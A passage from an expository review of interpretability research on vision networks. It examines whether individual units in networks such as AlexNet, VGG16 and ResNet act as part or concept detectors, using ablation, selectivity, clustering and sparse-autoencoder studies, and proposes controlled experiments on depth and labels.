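Units might come to represent whatever the training task requires, which would explain the results for parts, objects and colours. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that a network learns parts "to the degree it needs them", because the AlexNet trained on scenes had lower part scores than the one trained on object labels. Zhou and colleagues drew a similar conclusion in 2017 from the network trained to colour grey photographs, though it may have lacked colour detectors only because its input had no colour.

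The explanation has three premises: some concepts help with the task, training produces detectors for those concepts, and each detector is a single unit. The first two could be true without the third. For example, wheels might help a network recognise cars, but the network could detect them with a combination of units, none of which responds specifically to wheels.

The explanation can also become circular. If the only evidence that a task needs wheel detection is that wheel units appear, any result will fit the explanation. Testing it requires measuring how much detecting wheels helps the network with the task, without using the presence of wheel units as evidence.

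### Blacking out parts

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues provide such a measure for their detection-finetuned AlexNet. They blacked out one part of an object at a time, using the outlines in PASCAL-Part, and recorded how far the network's score for that object fell. The average drop over the n images that contain the part is:

δ = (1/n) · Σ (sᵢ − sᵢ′), with the sum running over those images

Here sᵢ is the score for the original image and sᵢ′ is the score with the part blacked out. A large δ means the network relies heavily on that part.

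The most important parts differed even between similar objects. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, while windows mattered most for buses. The torso was important for horses and cows but less so for cats and dogs. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the network relies on parts that are usually visible and look similar across examples. In these photographs, other objects often hide the wheels of buses, and many pictures of pets are close-ups of the face.

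Across the 105 parts, δ had a correlation of 0.65 with the AP of the best combination of fifth-layer units. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues take this as proof of the common assumption that networks learn the parts that help them recognise objects. However, δ correlated more strongly with the size of the part (0.87). Blacking out a horse's torso removes much more of the picture than blacking out its ear, and large parts are also easier to detect in this test (size and AP had a correlation of 0.7).

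The three correlations make it possible to estimate how closely δ and AP would be related among parts of equal size:

(0.65 − 0.87 × 0.70) / √[(1 − 0.87²) · (1 − 0.70²)] ≈ 0.12

The published figures are rounded, so the result could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.25. With 105 parts, a correlation below about 0.19 could easily be due to chance. So size may explain most of the relation between how much a part matters and how well units detect it.

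Some parts still fit the explanation that units represent what the task needs. Bicycle and motorbike wheels and people's heads cover only about 20 per cent of the object, but their AP is around 60, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found them very important for recognition. A fairer test would compare blacking out each part with blacking out a patch of the same size elsewhere on the object. This would also show how much of the drop in recognition comes from the black patch, which is unlike anything in the training photographs.

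### Removing units from AlexNet

The same formula can measure how much the network relies on a unit. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues left the photograph unchanged, set the activation map of one fifth-layer unit to zero, and recorded the drop in the object's score. They counted a unit as important for an object if its δ was more than twice the standard deviation of δ over all 256 units.

On average, 9 of the 256 units were important for each kind of object. Over all 16 kinds there were 105 important units, compared with the 144 there would be if no two objects shared any. The number nine depends on the threshold, and even random variation following a bell curve around zero would put about six units above it. The size of the effect is more informative:

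| Units removed | Average drop in the object's score, from 69.2 |
|---|---|
| The important units, about 9 | 48.6 |
| All the others, about 247 | 28.8 |

The researchers chose the important units because removing them lowered the score, so some drop was inevitable. But removing just nine units lowered the score more than removing all the rest. The two drops add up to more than 69.2, so the effects of the two groups are not independent.

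To see what the important units respond to, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used the descriptions from their human naming test:

| What the unit matches | All units | Important units |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the object | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Something else, such as a piece of a part or several parts together | 10% | 30% |
| No systematic pattern | 78% | 18% |

There is good evidence that the network uses its part units. About 18 units match a part of a given object, and three or four of them (roughly 20 per cent) are important for that object, compared with only about 2 per cent of the other units. But most part units are not important for the object whose part they match, and about a third of the important units match something other than a part. Training evidently produces detectors for useful patterns, whether or not those patterns have familiar names.

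Removing a unit shows what a trained network relies on but not what the task requires, because another network might recognise cars just as well with different units. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that removing some units affected most classes, removing others affected only particular classes, and some units were unimportant.

### Detector counts and accuracy on new images

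Zhou and colleagues found in 2017 that networks whose units matched more kinds of objects were more accurate on photographs from other collections, as might be expected if object detectors are useful.

This correlation could arise in several ways. Object detectors might make the features more useful, or training that produces useful features might produce object detectors as a side effect. A wider or deeper network might have more detectors and higher accuracy for separate reasons. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) raise this last possibility in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, about a similar correlation that Bau and colleagues reported. If a fixed share of units matches a concept, a network with more units will have more detectors even if the detectors contribute nothing to its accuracy.

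The number of detectors does not always predict which network is more accurate. ResNet-152 had fewer object detectors when trained on ImageNet than when trained on Places, but the ImageNet version gave the best results on some object datasets. Zhou and colleagues suggest that accuracy also depends on how well the detectors suit the new images. The rotation test is a clearer counterexample because it removed most of a layer's detectors but no information that a classifier could use.

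### Concepts spread over several units

Even if a task needs a concept, the network may not devote a unit to it. Some units are polysemantic, such as the one in the detection-finetuned AlexNet that responds to car wheels, cow legs and cat paws. Zhou and colleagues found similar cases in GoogLeNet, where one unit responds to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. Other units respond consistently to one concept. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found units that respond to wheels on several kinds of vehicle, and one that responds to grass behind most outdoor objects.

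A layer can represent a concept exactly even if all its units are polysemantic. Suppose one unit responds to wheels and legs, a second to legs and paws, and a third to wheels and paws, with these activations:

a₁ = w + l, a₂ = l + p, a₃ = w + p

No unit detects wheels alone, but the next layer can compute w = (a₁ + a₃ − a₂) / 2 with one filter, so the network does not need a wheel unit.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, tested whether groups of units detect parts better than single units do. They ran photographs of six kinds of vehicle through a VGG16 trained on ImageNet labels. At each position in a layer, they treated the activations of all the units as a vector and scaled it to a fixed length. They then clustered similar vectors without using part labels. To use a cluster as a detector, they measured how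 close a new vector was to the cluster's centre.

The table gives the mean AP, on a scale from 0 to 100, for labelled points such as wheels, headlights and wing tips. The scores in the last column come from a classifier trained on these points.

| Vehicle | Best single unit | Best cluster | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 38 | 45 | 58 |
| Motorbike | 35 | 45 | 56 |
| Bus | 42 | 49 | 68 |
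| Bicycle | 40 | 50 | 57 |
| Train | 25 | 30 | 49 |
| Aeroplane | 26 | 30 | 53 |

The clusters did better than single units on average for every vehicle, but not for every point. A single unit reached 86 for car wheels, only six below the best cluster. For the nose of an aeroplane, the best unit scored 41 and the best cluster 21. Some concepts are nearly as easy to find in one unit as in many. The classifier scored higher, so the layer contains more information about these points than can be read from single units or clusters.

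The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Wang and colleagues made a separate set of clusters for each kind of vehicle, whereas the units had developed to distinguish 1,000 categories. But there were 512 units to choose from in the layer, and only 176 clusters for cars. The rescaling was also essential, since without it the clusters for cars scored 35, slightly less than the best single units. Wang and colleagues infer that the pattern of activation across units, rather than its overall strength, carries the visual information.

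Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, represent a concept by a set of weights, one for each unit in a layer. A concept represented by a single unit would need only one nonzero weight. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) reports that Fong and Vedaldi recommended 16 units for object concepts. This is close to the average of 19 units in the part detectors that the genetic algorithm assembled, although the two methods combine units differently.

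### Whether networks depend on selective units

Morcos and colleagues questioned whether units that respond to specific things are especially useful. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average for all other classes. The result is 0 if all classes activate the unit equally and 1 if only one class activates it.

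In an 11-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-50, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing others. In the 11-layer network, trained on small photographs in ten classes, removing them did less harm, with a correlation of −0.43 between selectivity and harm. Most of this relation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. The researchers warn that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

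However, Morcos and colleagues measure selectivity for classes, not for concepts such as wheels. Suppose a wheel unit has an average activation of 1 for four of ten classes and 0 for the rest. Then μ₂ is 3/9 and the selectivity is only 0.5, even though the unit responds only to wheels. They acknowledge that their results may not apply to units selective for features rather than classes.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the average. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A fall of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the overall average by only 0.06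 points, so both groups' results can be correct.

For more than half of the units in this AlexNet's fifth layer, removing the unit lowered the accuracy of at least one class by over ten points. This figure uses the worst result among 365 classes, so chance alone would make it look large. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random mixtures of units, and this damaged the worst-affected class less than removing single units did. The worst-affected class was also related to the concepts a unit matched, since a classifier given only the strength of those matches correctly predicted the class for 39 per cent of units in two networks it had not been trained on.

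*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) similarly found that units matching objects are important for recognising scenes in a VGG16 trained on scenes. These results support the idea that ordinary training creates specialised units and that the network then relies on them. They don't show whether a network has to develop such units, because removing a unit only tests a network that trained with it.

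Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed that question by changing the training itself. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the average class selectivity of the units. With a penalty, networks learned to classify images using much less selective units:

| Network | Photographs | Reduction in selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
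| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | About +2% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times | None |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | About 20 times | About −2% |
| VGG16-like network | CIFAR-10 | 5 times | −0.5% |
| VGG16-like network | CIFAR-10 | 10 times | About −1% |

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in all three designs. The researchers trained 20 copies for each setting, so random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the drop. Class-selective units are therefore not necessary for good accuracy, and having more of them can reduce it.

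The networks might have kept the same class information but spread it over combinations of units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. In the two ResNets, this maximum fell as the penalty increased, so the penalty reduced selectivity in combinations as well as in single units. But in the last two convolutional layers, the maximum hardly changed, so the information there may have moved from single units to combinations. Those layers matter most here because most comparisons of depth and supervision count detectors in the last convolutional layer.

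These experiments also measured class selectivity rather than the match between units and concepts, so they do not show whether a network could recognise objects without units for wheels or lamps. A further experiment could penalise that match during training, then test whether the network still recognised objects and whether combinations of units still detected wheels.

### Consequences for depth and supervision

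A different depth or set of labels could change how a network distributes concepts among its units without changing which concepts it represents. Network Dissection would then find more or fewer detectors. In the example with wheels, legs and paws, replacing the three mixed units with one unit for each concept would raise the count from zero to three without adding any information.

An experiment with dropout nearly demonstrates this. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet on scenes while switching off a random half of its fifth-layer units at each training step. The network's accuracy was only 2 per cent lower than an ordinary AlexNet's, but far fewer of its fifth-layer units matched a concept. Removing any one fifth-layer unit also reduced accuracy on individual classes much less. The researchers conclude that dropout had spread information about each class across the layer. Fourth-layer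 units became more important to compensate, so comparing only the fifth layers would miss part of the change.

Batch normalisation may have a similar effect. Morcos and colleagues found that it made units less selective for single classes but increased each unit's total information about classes. Networks with batch normalisation also lost less accuracy when they removed many units. Deep designs such as ResNet normally use batch normalisation and AlexNet originally did not, so a comparison between them may partly reflect how each network distributes its concepts across units.

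The quality of the labels can also affect how much a network relies on individual units, even when the images and the network's design stay the same. Morcos and colleagues gave some of their training images random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising the images. As they removed more units, networks trained on random labels lost accuracy faster than those trained on correct ones. They did not identify which concepts the units detected, so the experiment does not show whether noisy labels lead to fewer detectors for concepts such as wheels.

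The spreading of concepts across units could also explain why Dai and colleagues found that adding labels to contrastive training increased the number of units that matched concepts but did not clearly increase the number of concepts matched. Labels may have concentrated concepts that the network already represented into single units. The result would be the same if labels only added more units that detect already matched concepts, so distinguishing the two explanations requires testing combinations of units.

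The part-detection experiments include a limited test of this kind, because the genetic algorithm could combine units. The scene-trained AlexNet's low score is therefore not due simply to different units responding to different examples of a part. But the algorithm only pooled detections and could not subtract one unit's activation from another's, as the wheel example requires, so it would have missed parts that the network represents that way.

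### Searching for directions instead of units

A weighted combination of units corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Sparse autoencoders search for such directions without needing a list of concepts. Let a be the list of activations of all the units at one position. A common version computes a longer list f and uses it to reconstruct a:

f = max(0, W·a + b), â = D·f + c

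Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise:

‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ fⱼ

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second keeps most entries of f at or near zero, and λ sets its strength. Each entry of f is a feature, and the matching column of D is its direction, which gives how much the feature adds to each unit. A feature belongs mainly to one unit if its column has only one large number, and is spread over the layer if it has many.

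Work on such directions supports the idea that units alone don't fully show what a network represents. Zimmermann and colleagues trained autoencoders that clearly helped in a ResNet-50 layer but not in a GoogLeNet layer, so the two networks may differ in how much their units mix concepts. But comparing one layer from each cannot show whether depth is responsible, especially since the designs differ in many other ways.

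More recent studies do not settle the matter either. The 2025 search for directions in Inception-v3 covered only one layer of one network, so it cannot show the effect of depth or labels. Colin and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to several vision transformers in 2026, but the most closely matched pair differed in width, not in the number of layers or the kind of labels.

To test whether a network has learned more concepts or only rearranged them, researchers could train networks that differ only in depth or only in labels, then count the concepts matched by single units and by directions found with autoencoders. If both counts rose with depth, the deeper network would probably represent more concepts. If only the unit count rose, depth would have concentrated existing concepts into single units. The autoencoders would need the same number of features and similar reconstruction errors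 in every network, because a longer list of features gives more chances to match a concept. Repeating the procedure on networks with random weights would show how many matches occur without training.
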